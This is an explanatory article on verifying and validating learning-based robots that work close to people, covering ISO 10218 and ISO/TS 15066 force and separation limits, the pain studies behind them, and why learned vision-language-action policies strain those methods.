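# Verifying and validating the safety of learning-based robots that work close to people

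## What does it mean to verify and validate a robot that works beside people?

Engineers verify and validate a system before people rely on it. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system and its specification are right for the actual use and the people involved. Engineers worked out how to do both for industrial robots when most robots repeated a programmed motion behind a fence.

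Many robots now work near people without safety fences. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are industrial arms that limit their own power and force so that they can run next to workers. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports that cobots made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots installed in 2023. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, 10% of industry respondents to the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey said they used cobots. Other kinds of robot are following, including a humanoid for work close to people that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) described the humanoid as a milestone for the industry.

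Developers are also replacing the programmed motion with a learned policy. This is a controller, usually a neural network, that learns from training data how to map what the robot senses to actions.

### Grades of close interaction

Close interaction means that a person and a robot work in a shared space, within reach of each other, where contact is possible or intended. The closer the interaction, the more a safety check has to cover.

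At the loosest grade, the person and the robot share space without contact. A robot sorts parts at one end of a bench while a worker assembles at the other, and safety means that they never touch. In turn-taking, both handle the same workpiece at different times. The robot sets down a housing and withdraws, then the worker fits the screws. At the next grade, they hold the same object at the same time, as when they carry a panel together or one passes a tool to the other. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) classes both cases as indirect physical interaction, because the two bodies meet only through the object. The closest grade is intended touch, as when a rehabilitation robot moves a patient's arm or a worker guides a robot by hand to teach it a motion. Here the robot has to perceive contact and respond to it properly, a requirement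 that recurs in the literature surveyed in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026).

The usual names for these grades can mislead because sources define them differently. The IFR's infographic *Collaborative Robots* uses "coexistence" for people and robots in separate workspaces without a fence, while EU-OSHA uses it for those who share a workspace but no task. Farajtabar and Charbonneau use "cooperation" for sequential work on an item, while the IFR uses it for simultaneous work on a shared task. A buyer therefore learns very little from a claim that a robot is "safe for cooperation" until someone describes the work in plain words.

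Most cobots in use today work at the looser grades, either side by side with people or taking turns with them, so most practical experience comes from those grades. Researchers are already collecting training data for the closer ones. *HABIT* (2026), a set of robot demonstrations recorded in spaces shared with people, includes "collaborator" tasks such as handing over an object and "coworker" tasks in which the robot must avoid touching the person. It also includes "supervisor" tasks, in which the robot must infer what a person wants from their gestures or examples. These are about communication and can occur at any distance.

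### A robot hands over a box cutter

A mobile robot in an assembly hall can illustrate most of the subject. It has a wheeled base, an arm, a gripper and cameras, and a learned policy chooses its motions. When a worker at a bench asks aloud for the box cutter, the robot picks it out from among other tools, drives to the bench, holds the cutter out and lets go once the worker has hold of it.

The robot shares space with everyone it passes on its way to the bench. Once there, it works on the same object as the worker, and the two are only centimetres from touching by accident. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) chose a robot-to-human handover as their case study because they judged it the most critical part of a cooperative manufacturing job. Handovers also matter outside factories. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*,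 Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine care-home robots that fetch water and hand coffee to frail residents who ask for it.

*Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) points out that people prefer to take a sharp tool by the handle, so a robot handing one over should grip it by the blade end.

Several things could go wrong:

- The arm or the base strikes the worker.
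- The gripper clamps a hand against the bench.
- The blade is open and moves towards the hand, or the cutter falls.
- The robot misreads the request and brings the wrong tool, or approaches someone who did not ask.
- The worker startles and jerks a hand into the blade.

### One failure of each kind

Suppose the specification limits this robot's gripper to an illustrative 250 millimetres per second when a person is within reach. An engineer measures the gripper and finds that it reaches 400 millimetres per second when the robot carries a heavy tool. This is a failure of verification because the robot broke a clear requirement. The engineer could establish the breach in an empty hall with a stopwatch and a camera.

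Now suppose the gripper stays under 250 in every test. The people who chose that limit had in mind a standing worker who watches the arm and takes the tool at chest height. But the worker at this bench uses a wheelchair, so the gripper arrives level with her face, and she cannot step back. The robot meets its specification, but the specification is wrong for her. To discover this, somebody has to find out who works at the bench and how they work, because more speed measurements would only compare the robot with the same limit.

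*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, an article in Communications of the ACM, explains that any guarantee about a system is relative to a specification, which in turn rests on assumptions. Robots of the same type are much alike, but the article says there is no "typical" human to model. People also grow less careful around a machine as they get used to it, so a limit that suited a worker in her first week may not suit her after six months.

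Webster and colleagues describe how a check can fail because of an error in the robot's design, in the model of the system, or in how an engineer wrote down the requirement.

Machine-safety practice includes both verification and validation. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the international standard ISO 13849-1 on the safety-related parts of machine controls, has one clause on verifying how reliable those parts are and another on validation, which includes validating the safety requirements specification itself. The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. ISO classes the testing of safety functions as validation, although much of that testing compares a machine with its specification.

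### The ordinary sequence of machine safety

Both checks come at the end of a longer procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies to machinery from 20 January 2027, lays down this procedure for manufacturers, and the 2010 standard ISO 12100 describes the method in more detail. The standard's successor was still a draft in the summer of 2026, when a notice from the German standards body DIN, *Safety of machinery* (2026), invited comments until 14 September.

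The manufacturer begins by defining the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and any misuse that is easy to predict from how people behave. The box-cutter robot's intended use might be to deliver closed cutters to trained workers at the benches in one hall. A predictable misuse is that a worker in a hurry grabs the cutter while the arm is still moving.

The next step is to list the hazards. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the blade. The search covers the machine's whole life, and ANSI, the American standards institute, names transport, installation, use and scrapping among the phases. The mishaps listed above would all go under the use phase, and EU-OSHA's catalogue for cobots has close counterparts to most of them: collisions, crushing, sharp tools, unclear signals and stress. It also includes too little trust, which makes workers anxious and distracted, and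 too much, which makes them less watchful.

The manufacturer then estimates the risk of each hazard by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. A severed tendon is more severe than a bruised forearm, and a worker who reaches for the gripper forty times a shift has more exposure than one who does so weekly. ISO acknowledges in its 2023 standard that any method of risk estimation will give varying results because the criteria are subjective. Two competent assessors can disagree about the risk from the same blade, and their disagreement affects every later step that relies on the estimate.

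If the risk is too high, the manufacturer has to reduce it, and the regulation fixes the order of the means:

1. Safe design comes first. A cutter whose blade retracts by itself removes much of the hazard, whatever the arm does.
2. Protective measures deal with what design cannot remove. They include guards, sensors and automatic stops.
3. Information comes last: warnings, training, and advice on gloves or other protective equipment.

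The order matters because each later measure depends on more things going right. A retracting blade still protects a tired worker who might overlook a warning label. A protective measure can also create a new hazard. A sheath over the blade prevents cuts in transit, but the worker then has to pull it off, perhaps while the gripper still holds the other end. The manufacturer therefore repeats the procedure until the remaining risk is acceptable, and then checks the result.

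### Safety functions, performance levels and safety cases

Many protective measures rely on the control system. A safety function is a part of that system whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. Examples are a speed limit and a protective stop, which halts the robot automatically when it crosses a safety limit. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), a designer specifying a safety function must state, among other things, what triggers it, what the machine must then do, how quickly, and how reliable the function has to be. For the box-cutter robot, the specification could require the arm to slow below its speed limit within a set fraction of a second when a person comes within a set distance.

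The performance level expresses that reliability as a grade from a (lowest) to e (highest), and each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists level e as an average of less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, which is more than 1,100 years of continuous running. The risk estimate determines which level a function needs, so a stop that protects a hand from a blade needs a higher level than one that protects it from a foam pad.

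A performance level measures how dependably a function does what it was specified to do, not whether the specification is right. The speed limit in the wheelchair example could reach level e and still be wrong for the woman at the bench.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, for instance that the robot can deliver cutters to trained workers in this hall at acceptable risk, and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by a test record, a calculation or a trial. This structure lets a critic find the weakest part of the argument. A safety case differs from conformity assessment, the legal procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the requirements for sale.

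### From a programmed trajectory to a learned policy

In a conventional installation, an engineer programs a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds, and the robot repeats it. Sensors may slow or halt the arm, or switch it to another stored path. An assessor can watch the whole motion before any worker comes near, then measure its speed and check the places where it could trap a hand.

Developers of a learned policy choose the training data and the training method, but they do not write the robot's path to the worker's hand. The network generates that motion each time from camera images. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the policy from components that people often confuse with it, such as a planner, which picks skills or proposes subgoals, and a vision-language model, which processes images and text. The policy selects the actions, and it can do so without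 a separate planner.

The box-cutter robot would probably run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on web data, then train it on robot demonstrations. The first VLA was RT-2, which represented robot actions as pieces of text. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, and that one prominent model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of data from robots that people operated by remote control.

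Kadam and Parsa write such a policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's input at time $t$, which consists of the images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the state of its joints $q_t$. The output $A_t$ is a "chunk" of the next $H$ actions. $\pi$ is a probability distribution over chunks, so in many designs the same view of the bench can lead to different motions on different runs. Chunks are used partly because a large network may compute only a few times a second, while the arm needs commands tens of times a second. Until the next chunk is ready, the arm follows commands computed from an earlier image. Most VLAs also use only the current observation. If the worker reached for the cutter and then drew her hand back, the next image shows her hand at rest, with no sign that she hesitated.

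An assessor of a learning-based robot has no finished trajectory to inspect, and a good test record may not carry over to a slightly different bench. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. The question is how to show, before such a robot starts work and throughout its service, that it is safe enough for the people within its reach.

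## How is a conventional collaborative robot shown to be safe?

For a robot with a programmed task, engineers follow ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with a gripper, tools and a task in a particular workplace. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Since September 2026, manufacturers in the EU who follow the new editions have been presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

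The detailed rules for robots that share space with people used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. Part 2 now contains most of them.

### Why the standard speaks of applications

ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative (ISO, 2025, introduction to Part 2). A robot application includes the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the program and the supporting equipment. Whether a load is harmful does not depend on which arm carries it. ISO gives the examples of a small hot metal bolt, which is harmful, and a large box of paper tissues, which is harmless.

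Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the belief that cobots are safe by design is dangerous, because it leads people to install them without adequate controls. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads ISO's working group on industrial robot safety, asked a 2016 safety conference whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application.

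The integrator therefore has to include the box cutter in the assessment, but not the drive across the hall, because Part 2 does not cover the hazards of moving around on a mobile platform. It also excludes healthcare and any place open to the public, so it does not apply at all to a robot that hands coffee to care-home residents.

### From risk assessment to measurement

The integrator begins with the general risk assessment of ISO 12100. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause. It shows that the list of tasks an integrator must consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now runs from commissioning to disposal. The integrator must also analyse possible contacts between a person and the moving parts, including the force, pressure and type of contact.

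The next step is to choose how to protect people. Part 2 describes three modes for collaborative applications:

- In hand-guided control, a person steers the arm directly.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps far enough away to stop before it touches anyone.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only below set limits of force and pressure.

An application can switch between modes, and each mode depends on safety functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default reliability grades. A protective stop and the reduced-speed limit (at most 250 millimetres per second) default to performance level d, and an emergency stop defaults to level c. A designer may depart from a default after a fuller risk assessment. Part 1 allows the lower level b for very weak robots, those with a moving arm of at most 10 kilograms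 that stay below 50 newtons of force and 250 millimetres per second.

Finally, the integrator checks the settings, measures contact forces where contact is allowed, and records the results. The instruction handbook for a collaborative application has to include details such as stopping distances, effective masses and contact areas.

### Speed and separation monitoring

In this mode, sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest person. If the distance falls below a calculated minimum, the robot makes a protective stop. Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO has moved the formulas for this minimum into a binding annex of Part 2. In simplified form, the calculation is

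$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $T_r$ the time the system takes to react and $T_s$ the time the robot takes to stop. With illustrative values for the box-cutter robot, the terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $v_h(T_r+T_s)$ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.4 s) = 0.8 m |
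| $v_r T_r$ | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.1 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's stopping distance once it brakes | 0.2 m |
| $C + Z$ | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, plus the measurement error for both positions | 0.2 m |
| $S$ | Minimum separation | 1.3 m |

The calculation assumes that the person and the robot move straight towards each other. In this example, the person's movement accounts for more than half the required distance, so slowing the robot can remove only part of it. Even a robot that moved very slowly and stopped the instant it braked would need 0.36 metres, made up of 0.16 metres for the person's movement during the reaction time and 0.2 metres for intrusion and measurement error.

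To show that the distance is adequate, an engineer has to know the robot's longest stopping time and stopping distance, usually by testing it at full speed with the heaviest load. Part 1 now describes safety functions that limit both values. The integrator also has to show that the sensors detect people reliably and that the stop achieves its performance level.

None of this can cover a handover in which the arm moves towards the worker's hand, because the distance has to shrink to zero. However, ISO/TS 15066 defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any *moving* hazardous part. The robot could therefore stop with the cutter held out and let the worker take it while a safety function monitors the robot's standstill. The arm would have to stay still until she had stepped back, so it could not follow her hand or correct its position.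 The gripper would still have to open, and an open blade can cut someone even when the robot is motionless. If the arm is to move within her reach, the integrator needs a mode that allows contact.

### Power and force limiting

ISO/TS 15066 sets different force limits for two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against the bench. In transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, the robot strikes a body part that can recoil. The limits are generally twice as high for transient contact.

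A robot controller can limit the robot's speed more easily than it can predict a force, so the integrator needs a formula that converts a permissible force into a permissible speed. Zanella and colleagues derive it from a simple model in which a robot with effective mass $m_R$ and speed $v$ hits a resting body part with effective mass $m_H$, and the tissue between them acts as a spring with stiffness $k$. An effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision, which can differ from the total mass of the arm or body part.

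The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. At that instant both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, this speed is

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v$$

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The spring holds the difference:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R+m_H)v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

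The quantity $\mu$ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores the energy $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal at the highest permissible force gives the highest permissible speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

When the robot clamps the body part, the part cannot recoil, so $m_H$ is effectively infinite and the reduced mass equals the robot's effective mass. The table applies the formula to a robot with an effective mass of 12 kilograms.

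| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Body part's effective mass | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 140 N | 75 N/mm | cannot recoil | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |
| Chest, clamped | 140 N | 25 N/mm | cannot recoil | 12 kg | 0.26 m/s |

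A robot can safely hit a free hand at a higher speed than it can hit the chest. The hand is three times as stiff, but it is so light that the robot pushes it aside. A hand trapped against the bench cannot move away, so the permissible speed drops to about a ninth of that for a free hand, which is below the standard's reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second.

The result for the clamped hand depends on which mass is used in the calculation, a choice that ISO/TS 15066 left open. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the same collision model. An integrator who followed it literally would use 140 newtons with the reduced mass for a free hand and get 0.68 metres per second, more than four times the speed in the table. They recommend using the robot's mass alone, which is convincing because a hand pressed against a bench cannot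 move away.

The constants match the specification. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the stiffness and mass values used here and gives a limit of 140 newtons for both the chest and the hand, which doubles to 280 for a transient contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) also gives 280 newtons for the back of the hand during the first half second and 140 after that. The 2025 edition appears to keep these values. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO retained the limits in Annex M of Part 2, and Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*, a vendor's reference page, describes the stiffness values and the body model as unchanged. Annex M is formally only informative, but the binding text refers integrators to it.

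The permitted speed depends so much on the body part that an integrator has to know which one the robot might hit. For the face, the specification gives a limit of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. Without any doubling, the same robot could approach at only 0.13 metres per second. This speed applies to the worker in the wheelchair, whose face is level with the gripper. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial installations have no system that can tell which body part is in the robot's way. Without one, the integrator has to assume that the robot will hit the most sensitive part within reach, typically the face, and this slows the work.

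### How heavy is the robot?

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. An arm with 22 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load would have an effective mass of 12 kilograms, as in the example.

The actual value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. A more exact formula is

$$m_u(q) = \left(u^{\top}\Lambda_v^{-1}(q)\,u\right)^{-1}$$

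where $q$ stands for the joint positions, $u$ for the direction of the impact, and the matrix $\Lambda_v^{-1}(q)$ describes how readily the contact point accelerates in each direction when something pushes it. An outstretched arm that strikes along its own length is hard to push back, so its effective mass in that direction is high.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticises the simple estimate because it usually overstates the robot's mass, which makes the speed limit "severely conservative". Zanella and colleagues agree that it often does, but warn that in some postures it understates the mass, which makes the calculated speed limit too high. An integrator who knows every posture in a programmed task can check for this in advance.

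The 2023 paper also objects that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that the force peaks before any bounce could begin, so the speed limit is the same whether or not they bounce.

### The pain studies behind the limits

The limits rest largely on experiments that deliberately caused slight pain. For ISO/TS 15066, researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. They used an algometer, a device that presses a rod against the skin with slowly increasing force. Behrens and Pliske (2019) used the same device in later tests and describe it in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. A supervisor turns a hand crank to drive the rod. When the pressure begins to hurt slightly, the volunteer pushes a handheld switch and the rod springs back.

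The Mainz study covered only clamping. For impacts, the specification's drafters applied a multiplier from the literature. The force limits also draw on earlier recommendations by the German accident insurers.

ISO set each limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers would already feel pain at the limit. The argument for accepting this is that pain starts well before injury. Behrens and Pliske found that the forces that hurt their volunteers were far lower than those that can cause severe injuries.

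Behrens, an engineer at the Fraunhofer IFF research institute, and Pliske, a trauma surgeon, reported three studies done between 2015 and 2019. They measured both impacts and clamping. They swung a weighted pendulum at volunteers, raising its speed in steps of about 0.01 metres per second until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow. The physicians ruled out testing the neck muscles because a volunteer could have lost consciousness, so the neck values are estimates.

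Their results cast doubt on the uniform doubling of force limits for impacts. The ratio of the impact limit to the clamping limit ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a finger joint. For two points on the chest, they found impact limits of 110 and 120 newtons, less than half of the 280 in the specification. These limits reduce the permissible speed against the chest in the example from 0.58 to about 0.25 metres per second or slightly less. The reduction is much smaller for the back of the non-dominant hand, where the limit of 250 newtons still allows 1.2 metres per second.

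Behrens and Pliske also disputed the Mainz pressure limits. With the same type of device, a smaller control group reported pain at much lower pressures. For the palm of the non-dominant hand, the limit was 70 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 260 in the Mainz study. The forces in the two studies were much closer, which suggests that the groups may have measured or analysed pressure differently. Behrens and Pliske added that a 2019 South Korean study produced results similar to their own.

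Behrens and Pliske compared the Mainz pressures with their own impact results and found that the impact limit was lower than the clamping limit at 19 of the 29 points. This is another reason to doubt the Mainz pressures, because it would mean that people tolerate a sustained squeeze better than a brief knock of the same pressure, whereas the force measurements and earlier research show the opposite.

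ISO said in 2016 that it expected the values to change. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the researchers have submitted the newer findings to the standards committees, which will take them into account in the next revision. But the 2025 edition kept the old values. Until ISO revises them, an integrator has good reason to use the lower Fraunhofer figures wherever the robot could strike the chest or press a small hard edge into the skin.

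### How engineers measure a contact

The integrator then has to test the speed formula's prediction on the installed robot. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes the test methods. The engineer places a pressure and force measurement device where a person could be and lets the robot run into it. A spring and a layer of damping material in the device imitate the body's tissue, while sensors record the force over time and the pressure distribution.

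To test for clamping, the engineer fixes the device where the robot could trap a body part. An impact is harder to reproduce because a real arm or hand would recoil. ISO describes two solutions. The engineer can use a measuring unit that moves when hit, or use a fixed device and convert its readings afterwards. The conversion is large in the example above, where a robot moving at 1.35 metres per second exerts 280 newtons on a free hand but, by the same formula, would exert almost 1,300 newtons on a device that cannot move. A device whose spring is stiffer or softer than the body part also distorts the result, and IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, publishes a conversion table to correct for this.

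Hartmann and colleagues explain that integrators rely on experience to choose the critical points to measure, and suggest that simulations could help. For a programmed handover, an engineer can follow the arm along its path, find where it moves fastest or could trap a hand, and measure there with the actual tool and load. Hartmann and colleagues expect the measurements to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, perhaps enough to deter some companies from using collaborative robots where they do not strictly need them.

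### Why a blade defeats the limits

Every calculation so far used a force limit, which suits blunt contact such as a padded arm against a shoulder. For smaller contact areas, the pressure matters more. Behrens and Pliske express the relation as

$$F(A) = \begin{cases} pA & \text{if } A \le A^* \\ F_{\max} & \text{if } A > A^* \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the contact area and $p$ the pressure limit. Up to the area $A^*$, the permissible force grows in proportion to the area. Beyond it, the force limit applies, however large the contact becomes.

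If one centimetre of the cutter's edge touches the worker's palm and the edge is a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the contact area is 0.001 square centimetres. Under the more generous Mainz limit of 260 newtons per square centimetre, the permissible force is 0.26 newtons, roughly the weight of a 27-gram object. The cutter could exceed that just by resting on her hand. A robot that met only the 140-newton clamping limit could press the edge into her palm with more than 500 times the permissible pressure. If the integrator put 0.26 newtons into the speed formula, the robot could approach at only about one millimetre per second.

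Even that figure would mean little, because the experiments tested nothing like a blade. The sharper of the two Fraunhofer probes had an edge rounded to a radius of 2 millimetres. In a draft report on contact between people and machinery, ISO sets the smallest contact area for evaluation at 0.8 square centimetres, 800 times the area in this example. The formula also treats skin as a spring that returns to its shape, but a blade cuts it. Much of the damage comes from the edge sliding along the skin, and ISO/PAS 5672 does not cover friction or shearing.

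Power and force limiting can therefore make the arm and the gripper acceptable, but not an exposed blade. The integrator has to deal with the blade by design, for instance with a self-retracting cutter and a gripper that encloses the blade end. The limits then apply to the parts the worker can touch, which are the blunt handle and the outside of the gripper. The robot also has to reliably detect that the blade is retracted before moving within her reach, because an exposed blade could cut her hand even in a handover that meets every force limit.

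## Why does that method fall short when the robot's behaviour is learned?

The method of ISO 10218 depends on five assumptions that an integrator can usually make, but a learned policy undermines all of them. The assumptions are that the tasks and hazards can be listed in advance, that the robot's behaviour follows from a specification people can read, that small changes in what the robot senses have small effects, that the robot stays the same after approval, and that people behave in much the same way whatever the robot does.

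### Tasks and hazards can be listed in advance

For a programmed handover, the integrator writes down one tool, one bench and one path, then looks for what could go wrong with each. A VLA accepts any sentence as a command. If a worker asks for "something to open this box", the robot might bring the cutter, a pair of scissors or a screwdriver, and each can injure her differently. Forty objects and twelve benches make 480 combinations, without counting variations in the wording or the worker's posture. The integrator could restrict the robot to one tool and a few fixed commands, but that would remove much of the reason for buying a VLA.

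A correct response to one phrasing of a request is weak evidence that the robot will handle another. In the real-robot experiments of *RobustVLA* (2025), synonyms, changed word order and superfluous words caused errors in the existing models used for comparison. An assessor who has watched the robot respond correctly to "bring me the box cutter" therefore cannot assume that it will do the same for "could you get me that knife over there".

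### Behaviour follows from a readable specification

When a programmed arm slows down near the bench, an engineer can find the instruction responsible in the program, but a learned policy has no such instruction. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. India adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification. Engineers therefore cannot trace a behaviour to an individual requirement.

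Suppose the developer wants the robot to offer the cutter handle first and adds demonstrations in which it does so. The policy may learn a different rule that fits the demonstrations equally well, such as "turn the gripper by 90 degrees". If someone then puts the cutter away the other way round, the robot will offer it blade first.

Good test scores can hide such a rule. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested VLAs in simulation under seven kinds of change. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Further tests indicated that the models relied less on the instruction than expected and may have taken cues from the scene, so the relatively small drop doesn't show that they understood language well. A robot that has mostly seen people at one bench ask for cutters might bring a cutter there whatever the worker says, and a tester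 would notice only by asking for something unusual.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the models still misinterpret limits on force, region and tolerance in complex physical interactions, even when the instruction states them. They also point to a shortage of detailed data on failures and near misses during contact, from which a model could learn those limits.

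### Small changes have small effects

An integrator can measure a few critical points on a programmed path because the physics between them is mostly predictable. For example, peak force is proportional to speed in the speed formula for contact, so an arm that moves 2% faster hits 2% harder. A neural network provides no comparable assurance that similar images will lead to similar motions.

Moving a robot's camera can make a learned model fail at most of the tasks it otherwise completes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a VLA that succeeded in about 89% of standard simulated tasks. It still succeeded in 88% with sensor noise added, the best result of any model compared, but in only 9.8% with the camera moved. Its result with sensor noise was therefore almost no help in predicting its result with the camera moved.

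Real robots have the same weakness. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained on several camera views put headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts from a new viewpoint. A policy trained with an improved method succeeded in 14 of 30, and in all 30 attempts at an easier task with a laptop lid.

When a technician cleans a camera and remounts it slightly off its old position, the change seems small to the technician but is mathematically large, because almost every pixel changes. A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, since a robot that misses a headphone stand hurts nobody. But the headphone task failed partly because the policy had trouble judging depth from the new angle, and the same error during a handover could push the cutter into the worker's hand.

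Contact makes the problem worse because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the equations of motion switch abruptly when a robot goes from free movement to impact, sticking or sliding. A slight error in the policy's timing can therefore cause the gripper to drag the cutter through the worker's fingers instead of letting go of it.

### The approved robot stays the same

When an integrator changes a programmed robot, an assessor can compare the old and new programs and concentrate on what changed. Developers often retrain learned policies on data from actual use, and after retraining the assessor has no unchanged part to leave out of the new tests. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against other risks. For example, if the developer adds demonstrations to improve the robot's grip on scissors, training may adjust the same network weights that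 control its grip on the cutter. Researchers have begun to study this problem in its own right, and the benchmark *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) includes upgrade safety.

A policy can also become unsuitable without anyone changing it. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, for instance because of a new sensor or different lighting. In concept drift, the input stays the same but the right response changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that determines how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If someone speeds up the machine, the same distance reading requires a different response.

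Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current state. In simulation, the network recognised 88.8% of the unsafe states under the default conditions, but only 74.7% when the floor had more grip. A new floor coating could have a similar effect in a factory, and the maintenance crew would have no reason to tell the robot's assessor.

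### The person's behaviour does not depend on the robot's

The formula for speed and separation monitoring uses a fixed speed for the person, 1.6 metres per second in the earlier example. This is reasonable for a robot that repeats one motion, because the worker settles into habits that an assessor can observe.

If the robot adapts too, it and the worker can change each other's behaviour. Suppose a worker at first waits until the arm has stopped, but after a month trusts it enough to reach out while it is still moving. The developer then retrains the policy on that month's successful handovers, in which her hand came to meet the gripper, and the new version approaches faster. She gets used to that and reaches even earlier. Every handover so far has gone well, but the safety margin has shrunk with each round, and nobody has tested the new policy with her new habits. The original trials don't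 cover this combination because they recorded how people behaved around the original policy.

This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Andrew Johnson of the chip designer Imagination Technologies warns against overlooking how people deal with a machine that changes through learning. Sathishkumar Balasubramanian of Siemens EDA says in the same article that it is too early to know how robots and people will interact. The article also describes a 2022 incident in which a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger because he had not moved his hand away before the robot moved. It does not suggest that the robot was adapting to him. The incident illustrates the simpler problem of a robot whose move was safe only if the person behaved as the designers expected.

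### A certified layer around an unverified policy

Engineers have a strong reply to all this. They can leave the policy unverified and put a small, conventional safety function between it and the motors. Suppose the policy requests a velocity $a$ and the highest permitted speed is $v_{\max}$. The safety function passes on

$$u = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \lVert a\rVert \le v_{\max} \\ v_{\max}\,\dfrac{a}{\lVert a\rVert} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

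so the commanded speed $\lVert u\rVert$ never exceeds $v_{\max}$, whatever the policy requests. The proof needs no information about the policy. It may have misheard the worker, seen a strange image or come out of retraining the night before. The assessor has to check only a few lines of logic, the sensors and the hardware that enforces the limit, and can grade them to performance level d in the usual way.

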